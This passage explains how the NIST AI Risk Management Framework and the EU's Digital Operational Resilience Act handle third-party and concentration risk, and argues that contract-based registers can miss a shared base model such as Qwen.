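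In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to have policies for third-party software and data, monitor the pretrained models they use, and prepare for failures in high-risk third-party systems. An organisation could do all of this for each supplier separately and still overlook a base model that two suppliers share.

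Financial rules address concentration more directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology service contracts. Before signing a contract that supports a critical function, firms must consider whether they could replace the provider and whether they already depend on it or on closely connected providers. European supervisors can also oversee technology providers that are critical to the whole sector, and Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties.

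These rules mostly track contracts and companies, so they can miss the shared components that cause common failures. Two suppliers with no business connection can both build on Qwen, and a bank's register may list them as separate providers. If the bank downloads Qwen itself for free, there may be no contract to register.
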